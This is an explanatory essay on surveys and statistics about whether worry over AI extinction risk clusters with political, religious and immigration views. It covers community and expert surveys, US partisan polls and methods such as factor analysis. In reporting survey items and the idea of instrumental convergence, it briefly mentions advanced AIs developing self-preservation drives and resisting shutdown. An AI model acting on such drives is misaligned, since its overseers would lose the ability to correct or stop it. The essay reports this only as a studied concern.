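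This shows some link between a general political value and an opinion about AI, but the two are closely related. A pause would probably require governments to restrict what companies do, and the liberty scale measures how people feel about government restrictions. The statement also concerns policy, so researchers who disagreed with it may have been just as worried about extinction as those who agreed. And a predictor's importance in a random forest doesn't show how strong the link is or whether it is positive or negative. One commenter assumed that a love of liberty explained why so many alignment researchers oppose a pause, but AE Studio pointed out that most of its sample supported one.

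Support for a pause also depended on who counted as an alignment researcher. Another commenter used the public tool to split the sample and found that about 55% of those who had published a paper on alignment supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. If newcomers also differ from established researchers in their politics, experience could create a correlation between political views and support for a pause.

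### The dispute over cause priorities

The most disputed result was that the other sample, effective altruists, rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, although they expected the community to prefer AI risk. On a five-point scale, they gave reducing AI and other existential risks an average of 3.84 and predicted that the community's average would be 4.43. About 30% thought the movement's shift towards longtermist causes had been positive, and about 35% disagreed.

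Rethink Priorities replied that this gave a misleading picture. In its own, much larger surveys, global poverty came only slightly ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare came well behind both. Highly engaged members gave more priority to AI risk and biosecurity than less engaged members did, and less to global poverty. AE Studio suggested that its sample differed because it contained only active members, who spent more than five hours a week on a cause. But that should have raised support for AI risk, since the more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations who answered one of Rethink Priorities' surveys ranked AI risk among their top causes.

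Differences in question wording may explain part of the conflict. AE Studio asked how "promising" each cause was, so respondents could call all of them very promising. Rethink Priorities asked how much priority or funding each should receive, which encourages people to choose between them. AE Studio accepted that its critic's figures deserved more weight in practical decisions, but it stood by its own figures as a description of its respondents.

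AE Studio's choice of whom to survey probably affected the results too. It sent technical alignment researchers to the other questionnaire, so the effective altruist sample left out many of the people most likely to consider AI the top priority. That alone would lower the average rating of AI risk. It would also narrow the range of opinion, which tends to make correlations harder to detect.

AE Studio defended itself by citing a Rethink Priorities report in which dissatisfied members complained that animals and global health got too little attention. Rethink Priorities answered that the passage concerned only 38 people, of whom eight mentioned animals and four mentioned global poverty.

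Rethink Priorities found that more engaged members of the movement gave higher priority to both AI risk and animal welfare than less engaged members did. The two concerns could therefore correlate across the whole movement even if neither has anything to do with the other. This pattern could arise because both concerns rest on a shared premise, because members absorb the movement's opinions over the years, or because people who hold only one of the two views tend to drift away.

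The causes people support don't divide neatly into two groups, though. Rethink Priorities found that support for animal welfare, usually grouped with global poverty as a near-term cause, was about as closely associated with support for biosecurity as with support for global poverty. It also suggested that the division between near-term and long-term causes may come from what kinds of evidence people trust rather than how much they value the distant future. That would be a version of the shared-reasoning explanation, but the exchange doesn't test it.

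### Field's survey of AI experts

AI researchers are a useful comparison because many of them have never belonged to any of these communities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey that Severin Field ran during a fellowship in Cambridge. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, and the final sample had 111 respondents. Most of the AI safety researchers in it came from his fellowship programme.

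Field had a language model extract objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned the nine main ones into statements for respondents to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In this survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a system better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives shortened statements, the share of all respondents who agreed with each, and the average rating in each group.

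| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
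| We can always turn off a badly behaved AI | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Every average in the safety researchers' column is a whole number of sevenths, so the column probably represents only seven people.

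Field then drew a network of the answers with the strongest correlations, linking two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variance, so many of these links may be weak. But most of them are probably not due to chance, because nine statements make 36 pairs, and in a sample of 111, fewer than one pair on average should reach that threshold by chance.

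The links formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who thought that future AIs will be tools also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn a machine off. In the second, people who expected AIs to develop drives of their own tended to think that researchers should be concerned. Views on when AGI should be built followed the same division. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the statement about turning AIs off an average of 3.4, while those who never wanted AGI gave it 1.8.

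Field describes the clusters as two worldviews, but the network groups statements, not people, so the experts may not fall into two camps. They could be spread evenly along a single line from unconcerned to very concerned. People at one end would agree with the "tool" statements and reject the "agent" ones, and people at the other end would do the reverse, so the two sets of statements would be negatively correlated. If the network shows only positive correlations, as Field's description of the threshold suggests, it would omit the links between the two sets, and they would appear as separate clusters.

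Some of the constraint is also close to logical: a person who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated has an obvious reason to doubt that researchers should worry about them. All nine statements concern AI, so we can't tell from strong correlations between them whether the same experts also agree with one another about religion or immigration.

The statement about moral concern for AIs is the one least tied to the risk itself, and Field found that it correlated little with the others. He also says support for it was similar across groups, although safety researchers rated it a full point higher than academics did. With seven people in the group, part of that gap could be chance.

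Respondents' written comments suggest that experts can dismiss catastrophic risk for politically opposite reasons. Asked about misconceptions, one wrote that the most pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another objected to a passage about AI progress, saying that the United States was copying Europe's restrictions while enemy nations overtook it. These two people might give similar answers about extinction but opposite answers about business regulation. If such cases are common, answers on the two subjects would be only weakly correlated, even though both people's views of AI are political. Two comments can't show that such cases are common, and Field didn't ask about politics.

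### Knowledge or membership

The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with AI safety terms. He asked about terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Familiarity with the term correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AIs that become more capable than humans), 15% thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

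Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. That may be true of an expert who has never considered why a machine might resist being turned off. But the terms come largely from the AI safety community, so knowing them also suggests that someone has spent time there. People may have learned the terms because they were already worried, or they may have become worried because the colleagues who taught them the terms were worried.

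The few safety researchers in the sample could account for much of the correlation. They made up about 8% of those who answered, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else's. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, combining the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.15, even if familiarity and opinion were unrelated within each group. That is roughly two-thirds of the correlation Field reports. Repeating the analysis with only the academics would show how much of the correlation remains.

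Conversely, the most concerned respondents in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with technical machine learning concepts, such as Markov random fields. By the same reasoning, a sceptic could claim that concern comes from ignorance of how AI works. Each side knows its own field best, which doesn't by itself show who is right about the risk.

If ignorance caused the scepticism, reading about the risk should reduce it. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had any effect. This is only weak evidence against the ignorance explanation, because just 87 people took part, about 22 per text, and a short passage can't teach someone a whole literature. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 is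 stronger evidence, since weeks of reading and argument hardly changed its sceptics' estimates. But most of those sceptics were forecasters, and AI researchers who have never encountered the arguments might react differently.

### Distant opinions inside these communities

None of these results measures the correlation between concern about extinction from AI and opinions on immigration, religion or economic policy. Alexander's analysis compared calibration with answers about catastrophe and about immigration, but did not compare those answers with each other. AE Studio connected a political value with support for a pause, not with concern about extinction. Field found clear clustering, but only among opinions about AI. The surveys do show that these communities are unusually secular and have few conservative members, which is enough to explain why an outsider would expect someone worried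 about AI to be an atheist.

If researchers found similar correlations in surveys of LessWrong, Astral Codex Ten and effective altruism, they should not treat the results as independent, because the same people could produce the correlation in all three. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 88 of the 186 respondents to that year's LessWrong census had also taken the Astral Codex Ten survey. In the 2023 census, 63% of respondents considered themselves at least partly effective altruists.

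The Astral Codex Ten files are the best place to start. A researcher would first have to check which questions about AI risk and politics Alexander left in them, and then compare the answers among people of similar age, sex and country. With about 5,500 respondents, a correlation of 0.05 would be clearly distinguishable from zero. If the correlation between worry about AI and opinions on immigration were smaller than that, knowing how worried one of the blog's readers is about AI would be practically useless for guessing what they think about immigration. The two opinions could still go together in the general public, where views on both vary more.

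## Surveys of the general public

Most people have never visited LessWrong or met an effective altruist, so the general public is a useful comparison group. If a habit of reasoning or a political ideology were enough to make concern about AI risk correlate with unrelated opinions, the correlation should also appear in this group.

Finding no correlation among the general public would not refute the shared-reasoning explanation, though, because many people have never thought about AI long enough to connect it with anything else. Suppose one American in ten has thought about it that long, and that among those people fear of extinction correlates at 0.30 with an opinion on some unrelated subject. If there is no correlation among the other nine in ten, and both groups have the same averages and spread on the two questions, the correlation across the whole public is only 0.03.

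### Sixteen worries with one common factor

Travis M.'s study, published by Clearer Thinking, surveyed 403 Americans from an online recruitment platform about sixteen concerns. A factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden scales behind many answers, found one dominant factor that accounted for about half of the variance. This result follows almost directly from the average correlation of 0.48 between the concerns, because with sixteen questions the main factor then has to account for about (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16, or 51%, of the variance.

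Travis M. then tried to predict each person's average concern from twelve characteristics, including age, gender, education, income, religiosity, knowledge of AI and three measures of conservatism. Together they explained 8% of the variance. Twelve characteristics unrelated to concern would explain about 3% by chance in a sample this size, so the true figure is probably nearer 5%. Only being a woman and being spiritual clearly predicted greater concern, and both effects were small.

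The three measures of conservatism (general, fiscal and social) overlap, so an analysis that includes all three can make each look irrelevant even if politics matters. Simple correlations don't have this problem. They linked conservatism only to less worry about inequality and about bias, so politics seems to have affected what people worried about more than how much they worried. But Travis M. listed only correlations stronger than 0.15, which would leave out, for example, a correlation of 0.13 between conservatism and fear of superintelligence.

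Of the sixteen concerns in the questionnaire, the closest to extinction was superintelligence, described as an AI that far surpasses people in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully. It ranked thirteenth, and spirituality was the only listed characteristic that correlated with concern about it (r = 0.20). Religious people were also slightly more concerned than others that AI systems might suffer (r = 0.16). Atheism did not go with worry in this sample, although worried atheists may be common on forums such as LessWrong, whose readers are mostly atheist.

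### Concern by party

Pew Research Center recruits its survey panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so its results represent Americans better than those from an online platform's volunteers. It regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025, counting independents who lean towards a party. In 2023 the figures were 59% and 46%, and in 2021 the Democratic figure was 31%. Tech Brew (2025) puts the Republican figure about 15 points above the Democratic one in both 2021 and 2023.

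If the two parties are equally large, the 2023 gap corresponds to a correlation of 0.13 between being a Republican and being more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the correlation was about −0.01. A researcher asking whether concern about AI was partisan would have reached different conclusions in the two years.

Age was a possible confounder in 2023. About 60% of people over 50 were more concerned than excited that year, compared with about 45% of younger adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). But even if the share of over-50s was ten points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, age would account for only about 1.5 points of the 13-point gap. The age difference had shrunk by June 2026, when 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, slightly above the national figure of 52%.

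Rethink Priorities found a partisan difference a few months before Pew found none. Between February and April 2025, it asked roughly 5,600 US adults in its Pulse survey how much they worried about AI's effects on their lives and on society. More than half answered "only a little bit" (37%) or "not at all" (19%). Democrats worried more than Republicans, with independents in between.

The two results are compatible because Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, while Pulse asks only about worry. Pew would not count someone who is very worried about AI but equally excited as more concerned than excited, but it would count someone who is slightly worried and not excited. Pew's question therefore captures the views of people who simply dislike AI better than those of people in AI safety, many of whom expect great benefits if the technology doesn't go wrong.

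Pulse also gave about half of its respondents statements to rate from −3 to +3. On average, they agreed that AI poses significant danger (1.2) and slightly disagreed with speeding up its development (−0.3). Agreement with statements about risk rose steadily from Republicans to independents to Democrats. Independents were as negative as Democrats about speeding up development.

Surprisingly, respondents who agreed that researchers should focus on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and not on speculative ones also tended to agree that AI poses significant danger. In the public argument about AI, the ethics camp uses the first claim to criticise the safety camp. A habit of agreeing with every statement can't fully explain the result, because agreement with the statement about speeding up AI correlated negatively with agreement with the rest. Rethink Priorities suspects that the statements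 about risk all measure a broad tendency to be concerned about AI. Apparently, much as Converse would have expected, most Americans have not learned that the two camps are rivals.

### Extinction, asked about directly

Concern about AI in daily life is a poor proxy for concern about extinction. In 2023, Republicans were clearly more concerned than Democrats about AI in daily life, but YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that nearly equal shares of liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were worried about AI ending humanity that year. In 2026, the figures were 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives.

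The 2026 gap corresponds to a correlation of 0.17 if there are equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. This figure leaves out moderates, which exaggerates the correlation. If a third of the public is moderate and falls halfway between the two groups, the correlation is 0.14. Among liberals and conservatives only, guessing that every liberal was worried and no conservative was would be right between 58% and 59% of the time.

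A poll for Politico found a smaller difference. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a research firm's survey of 2,064 adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September 2026, which grouped people by their 2024 vote. About 70% on the left and 61% on the right thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On each side, 17% thought this outcome almost certain. Nearly all the difference came from people who chose "significant" risk, 26% on the left and 17% on the right. The same bet would have won only about 55% of the time.

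Even on these questions, people who give the same answer may fear different things. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many respondents who are concerned about human survival may be thinking of a war or a terrorist attack rather than the uncontrollable machines that LessWrong's readers argue about.

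Explanations based on a stable habit of reasoning don't easily account for the change since 2023, because millions of liberals are unlikely to have changed how they think in three years. Shared identity could explain it more easily. By September 2026, Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence and Donald Trump had rejected the idea. But two polls three years apart can't show that liberals were following their politicians. Liberals may instead have reacted more strongly than conservatives to the same news.

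### Rules, and who would make them

Most Democrats and Republicans want AI companies to face restrictions. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) describes an AI Policy Institute poll in which 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that nobody should build a powerful AI before it is controllable. In both parties, 72% supported mandatory safety tests before release. High overall support doesn't by itself guarantee that the parties agree. If 16% of voters rejected a proposal and all of them belonged to one of two equally sized parties, the correlation between party and opinion would still be 0.44.

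The parties disagree much more about who should regulate AI than about whether it needs rules. In a Pew survey from March 2025, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Headlines that said the parties "differ on regulation" were reporting this difference in trust.

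Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows how much trust in the government to regulate AI depends on who is in office. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. In February 2026, under Donald Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt this way. Members of the two parties had been equally likely to doubt that American companies would develop AI responsibly, but by 2026 the share with doubts was 12 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

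Questions worded in other ways divide the parties more. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes an Annenberg survey in which 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was smaller than the gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

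The table converts these results into correlations, assuming the two parties are the same size and excluding everyone else. A positive number means Democrats were more likely to agree.

| View | Republicans | Democrats | Correlation with party | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (2023) | 59% | 46% | −0.13 | Anderson and Bishop |
| The same view (2025) | 50% | 51% | 0.01 | Anderson and Bishop |
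| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (2026) | 61% | about 70% | 0.10 | The Blaze |
| Don't build AI until it is controllable (2026) | 83% | 84% | 0.01 | Tech.co |
| Pause AI development (2026) | 44% | 58% | 0.14 | The Blaze |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI (2026) | 61% | 74% | 0.14 | Pew Research Center |
| Coordinate AI rules with other countries (2026) | about 40% | about 60% | 0.20 | Fox News |
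| Trust the EU to regulate AI (2025) | 33% | 54% | 0.21 | Anderson and Bishop |
| Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump (2026) | 8% | 73% | 0.66 | The Brighter Side |

The largest correlations come from questions that mention foreign governments or politicians. Such questions would divide the parties on almost any subject, so we learn little about AI from them. Comparing answers about a pause with answers about a ban on uncontrollable AI is more informative, because the two proposals are similar. Politico's question made people choose between pausing and carrying on, and 40% of voters on the right preferred to carry on. Agreeing that AI should be controllable requires no sacrifice, but a pause does, and the parties may differ over whether that sacrifice is worthwhile.

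### Beliefs about winners and losers

Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two co-authors found different political divisions. Their article in *Public Opinion Quarterly* draws on a YouGov survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians from November 2023. Respondents said how they expected AI to affect the economy, such as whether it would replace workers or make them more productive, and what would happen to wages, hiring and prices. The researchers then used latent class analysis, which infers groups of people from their patterns of answers.

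*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes four groups of people. "Complementers" expect AI to help people do their jobs, "Substituters" expect it to take those jobs, "Skeptics" doubt that it will have the effects its promoters promise, and "Uncertains" don't know what to expect. These beliefs went together with policy preferences and with how people vote. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses, such as bans on certain automated systems, to policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining programmes (both examples are from Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*).

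Substituters were also more likely to support restrictions on immigration. This is the general-public result closest to the claim about Nora and Paul, because it connects a belief about AI with an opinion on immigration. But the two opinions aren't very distant, since a person who wants to protect existing jobs may see software and foreign workers as the same kind of competition. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, another article by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, compares AI with trade on the grounds that both could lower prices and threaten some workers. A shared premise about jobs could produce the link without group loyalty.

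Nora fears AI and wants more immigration, whereas Substituters fear AI and tend to want less. Both patterns could be real if people who worry about extinction tend to favour immigration and people who worry about jobs tend to oppose it. A survey that measured only how worried people were about AI would mix the two groups, and their opposite tendencies could cancel out.

The link with party could be real but very weak, because in a sample of 6,056 any correlation above about 0.025 is statistically significant. Magistro and her colleagues warn that politicians could exploit the divisions, and this warning could prove right even if the divisions are still small.

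### How all of these results can be true

Two parties can worry equally about AI while expecting different harms. This is one way that Borwein and colleagues could be right along with Travis M., who concluded that AI had not become a partisan issue. Suppose Substituters make up 40% of one party and 20% of the other, and Skeptics make up 20% of the first and 40% of the second. If the two groups are equally worried, Substituters about jobs and Skeptics about shoddy products, average worry will be the same in both parties. But if the parties are the same size, a Substituter will be twice as likely to belong to the first party as to the second.

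Travis M.'s own results on inequality and bias show this on a smaller scale. An average across sixteen concerns measures general unease about AI well, but it is a poor way to find out which worries are associated with which party.

The two studies may conflict more because they surveyed people at different times than because they asked different questions. The article in *Public Opinion Quarterly* was in the news in July 2026, but its data are from November 2023, the year Pew found a 13-point gap between the parties. Travis M. collected data in October 2025, four months after Pew found no gap.

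Policy views also depend on trust in whoever would carry out the policy. A Democrat who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may still oppose giving the Trump administration power over AI, and a Republican who expects the same may object to international rules.

### Researchers and the public on machine experience

A survey of AI researchers and the public shows the same separation between forecasts and policy. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 about whether AI systems will ever have experiences, such as seeing a colour or feeling pain. The team chose the public sample to match the country in age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. The researchers had all published in leading AI venues, but only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part.

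The two groups made similar forecasts. Researchers gave a median probability of 70% that such a system will exist by 2100, and the public gave 60%. When asked for the year by which it would be 50% likely to exist, both groups gave a median answer of 2050. Members of the public were somewhat more likely to think it would never happen.

The public and researchers differed much more over what to do about AI with subjective experience. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while researchers were split, with 41% in favour and 40% against. About 41% of the public but only 17% of researchers thought that developers should never choose to build them. Part of the reason may be that more of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it (59%, compared with 46% of researchers). Researchers might also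 oppose restrictions because they would apply to their own work.

A study that pooled experts with ordinary people would therefore probably find a correlation between support for regulation and any unrelated opinion on which the two groups differ, such as religion. The team examined how political views and religiosity predicted answers within each group, but treated those regressions as exploratory and reported them only in the supplement. Researchers were evenly split on immediate regulation, so their answers vary enough for an effect of politics to show. If politics had the same effect on researchers as on the public, that would favour an explanation based on general ideology over one specific to AI communities.

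### Beyond the United States

The party comparisons all come from the United States, so they can't show whether the link between politics and concern about AI risk changes direction depending on local political alliances, as the shared-identity explanation implies. Testing this requires asking the same question about extinction in several countries and breaking down the answers by party or ideology.

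Canadian evidence allows only a partial comparison because it mainly covers economic questions. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 1,100 local Canadian politicians and 5,510 of their constituents, and found that the two groups had systematically different theories of how AI will affect firms, consumers and workers. A party's supporters therefore may not share its politicians' views, even about jobs. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, found that attitudes can vary significantly between regions and warned against generalising from the countries it covered. The views of Republicans and Democrats on extinction risk are a poor guide to those of German Christian Democrats or Indian nationalists.

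## Statistical methods for finding clusters in survey answers

Most of the correlations described so far are between two answers, but a belief cluster usually contains more than two opinions. The public files from the community surveys are large tables with a row for each respondent and a column for each question. Several methods can find clusters in such a table, but they define a cluster differently, so two careful researchers can find different clusters in the same answers.

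The researcher must first turn the answers into numbers. Scoring "strongly disagree" as 1 and "strongly agree" as 5 treats every step on the scale as equally large, though the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may be small. A polychoric correlation avoids this by assuming that people's underlying opinions follow a bell curve and that their answers depend on which thresholds those opinions pass. The researcher must also decide how to handle skipped questions. If each correlation uses everyone who answered both of its questions, different correlations in the same table describe slightly different groups of people.

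### The correlation matrix

A correlation matrix lists the correlation between every pair of questions. With q questions there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, so 40 questions give 780. This invented matrix covers four opinions on a forum like Nora and Paul's:

| | Fears extinction | Favours cryonics | Is an atheist | Wants more immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears extinction | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
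| Favours cryonics | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Is an atheist | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Wants more immigration | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1 |

All six correlations are positive, so these opinions form a cluster. This conclusion requires few assumptions. But a correlation measures only a straight-line relationship. If the most and least worried members both wanted less immigration than the members in between, the correlation between worry and support for immigration could be zero. It could also be zero if it were 0.30 in one half of the forum and −0.30 in the other. The matrix also doesn't show why the opinions are correlated.

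### Holding community identification constant

If shared identity explains the link between fear of extinction and views on immigration, the link should disappear among people who identify equally strongly with the community. To test this, a survey needs a question about identification, such as how much being a member matters to the respondent. The researcher can then calculate a partial correlation, which removes from each opinion whatever a straight line can predict from identification, and correlates what is left. For opinions A and B and identification C, the formula is

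r(AB·C) = (r(AB) − r(AC) × r(BC)) / √((1 − r(AC)²)(1 − r(BC)²))

Suppose fear of extinction correlates with identification at 0.5, and support for immigration correlates with it at 0.4. Identification alone would then produce a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 between the two opinions. If 0.20 is what the survey finds, the top of the formula is zero and so is the partial correlation. If the survey finds 0.35 instead, the partial correlation is

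(0.35 − 0.20) / √(0.75 × 0.84) = 0.15 / 0.794 ≈ 0.19

In this second case, something besides identification connects the opinions. It could be a shared premise, a confounder such as age, or a second community that the survey didn't ask about.

*Generalized Network Psychometrics* (2016) points out that two variables can have a partial correlation of zero after controlling for a third, whether that third variable causes both or is a step on the way from one to the other. The forum may have taught Nora both opinions, or it may have taught her only its view of immigration, after she joined because she already feared extinction from AI.

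Measurement error can also make the explanation fail a test that it should pass. Reliability is the share of the variance in people's scores that reflects real differences between them, and the rest is noise from things like misreading or mood. If the question about identification has a reliability of 0.7, its correlations with the two opinions shrink by a factor of √0.7, from 0.5 and 0.4 to about 0.42 and 0.33. The correlation of 0.20 between the opinions stays the same. The partial correlation, which should be zero, becomes

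(0.20 − 0.14) / √(0.825 × 0.888) ≈ 0.07

This remainder comes from measurement error alone, but it looks like a sign of shared reasoning. A larger survey makes the problem worse, because with 5,500 respondents 0.07 would be about five standard errors from zero. Averaging three equally good questions helps. If their errors are unrelated, the average has a reliability of about 0.88, which cuts the false remainder to 0.03.

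A more serious problem arises if the opinions cause identification. Suppose fear of extinction and support for immigration are unrelated, but people who hold either view come to feel at home on the forum, so that the correlations with identification are again 0.5 and 0.4. Holding identification constant changes the correlation between the opinions from zero to −0.20 / 0.794, or about −0.25. The researcher has created a link by controlling for a common effect, much as a selective community creates one by recruiting.

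The same mistake can hide a real link. If a shared premise makes the two opinions correlate at 0.20, and both opinions then strengthen identification, the partial correlation can be zero. The researcher would then attribute the correlation to the community, even though it existed before anyone joined. The formula can't distinguish these cases, so the researcher needs outside information about whether the opinions or the identification came first.

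### Factor analysis

Factor analysis assumes that a few hidden dimensions lie behind many answers. With one dimension, a person's answer to question j is

xⱼ = λⱼη + εⱼ

where η is her position on the hidden dimension, or factor. The loading λⱼ is the strength of the question's connection to the factor, and εⱼ is everything else that affects her answer. If the leftover parts are unrelated to one another, and all the variables are in standard units, the correlation between two questions is the product of their loadings.

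The invented matrix fits this model exactly, with loadings of 0.7 for extinction, 0.6 for cryonics, 0.5 for atheism and 0.3 for immigration. For example, the correlation between extinction and immigration is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Four loadings replace six correlations here, and with 40 questions, 40 loadings would replace 780 correlations.

The one-factor model can be tested with four questions, which can be split into two pairs in three ways. If the model is right, multiplying the correlations within the two pairs gives the same product for each split. Here all three products are 0.063 (0.42 × 0.15, 0.35 × 0.18 and 0.21 × 0.30). If the correlation between the extinction and immigration questions were 0.35 instead of 0.21, the last product would be 0.105, and one factor could not explain all the correlations. Three questions are too few for this test, because one factor can fit almost any three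 positive correlations perfectly.

The output is a set of loadings and an estimated position on the factor for each person. The researcher has to name the factor. Given the same loadings, someone who expected shared premises might call the factor in the example "materialism", while someone who expected shared identity might call it "loyalty to the forum". A tendency to agree with every statement or a general tendency to worry can also produce a factor. The tendency to worry is one possible explanation for the single factor that Travis M. found behind sixteen concerns about AI.

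Researchers decide how many factors to keep partly by judgement. They often compare the real data with random tables of the same size and keep only the factors that account for more variance than their random counterparts. If they keep two or more, they can also rotate them, as a mapmaker can turn the grid on a map. Rotation changes every loading but not how well the factors fit the data. One rotation might give a "technology" factor and a "politics" factor, while another gives two mixtures of them, and the data can't show which is right.

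Factor analysis also normally assumes that one set of loadings applies to all respondents. If two groups combine the same opinions in opposite ways, those loadings may not describe either group.

### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis replaces the hidden dimension with hidden types of people. It assumes that everyone belongs to one type, and that within a type the answers are unrelated to one another. The correlations in the full sample then come entirely from mixing the types. If π is a type's share of the population, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that its members give particular answers, then the share of people who give a whole pattern of answers is the sum over all types of

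π × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

Suppose a forum has two types of members in equal numbers. In the first type, 80% fear extinction from AI and 80% want more immigration. In the second, 20% hold each view. If the two views are unrelated within each type, the share of all members who hold both is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 34%. Another 34% hold neither, 16% only fear extinction, and 16% only want more immigration. The correlation across the whole forum is nevertheless 0.36. A member who holds both views has a 0.32 / 0.34, or about 94%, chance of belonging to the first type.

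A real analysis starts with the patterns of answers and infers the types from them. It estimates the size of each type, the answers typical of it, and each person's probability of belonging to it. Two yes-or-no questions are too few, because many different pairs of types would produce the same percentages for the four possible combinations of answers. Identifying two types takes at least three such questions, and identifying more types takes more questions.

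Researchers also have to choose the number of types. Each extra type improves the fit, so they use a score that penalizes complexity, such as the Bayesian information criterion. Borwein and colleagues used this kind of analysis to find four groups in beliefs about AI and the economy.

The types may not be real groups. If people differ only by degree, along a line from unconcerned to very concerned, the method can cut the line into three or four segments and report them as types. A larger sample tends to support more segments, because the evidence for each small improvement in fit grows while the penalty for adding segments hardly changes. People who agree with everything can also create a false type, and so can two nearly identical questions, since their answers will be related within every real type. One sign of distinct types would be combinations of views that don't fit on a single line.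 For example, if one type fears job losses but not extinction, and another the reverse, no ranking from unconcerned to very concerned can describe both.

### Belief networks

*Belief Network Analysis* (Boutyline and Vaisey, 2017) builds on Converse's idea that constraint holds opinions together. It treats each belief as a point in a network and connects every pair of points by a line of length 1/r², where r is the correlation between the two beliefs, so strongly correlated beliefs are close together. The method then finds the shortest route between every two beliefs and measures how central a belief is by the share of these routes that pass through it.

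With the earlier correlations of 0.5 and 0.4 with identification, the route from fear of extinction to immigration through identification has a length of 1/0.25 + 1/0.16 = 10.25. If the two opinions correlate at 0.20, the direct line has a length of 25, so the shortest route runs through identification. If they correlate at 0.35, the direct line has a length of about 8.2 and is the shortest route.

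Boutyline and Vaisey proved that, under certain assumptions, this count identifies the belief from which the others came. They assumed that a person starts with one belief, derives others from it imperfectly, and then derives more from those. Adding up each belief's correlations can fail in such a system, because a belief one step from the original may correlate strongly with the beliefs derived from it and so score higher than the original.

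They used the method to test the linguist George Lakoff's theory that people think of the nation as a family. He argued that conservatives apply the model of a strict father to politics and liberals that of a nurturing parent, so views about raising children should be central to political belief. Those views were not central in data from the 2000 American National Election Study, with 1,543 respondents and 40 beliefs. Three questions about parenting together lay on 7% of the shortest routes, compared with 35% for how liberal or conservative people called themselves and 12% for the next most central belief, in limited government.

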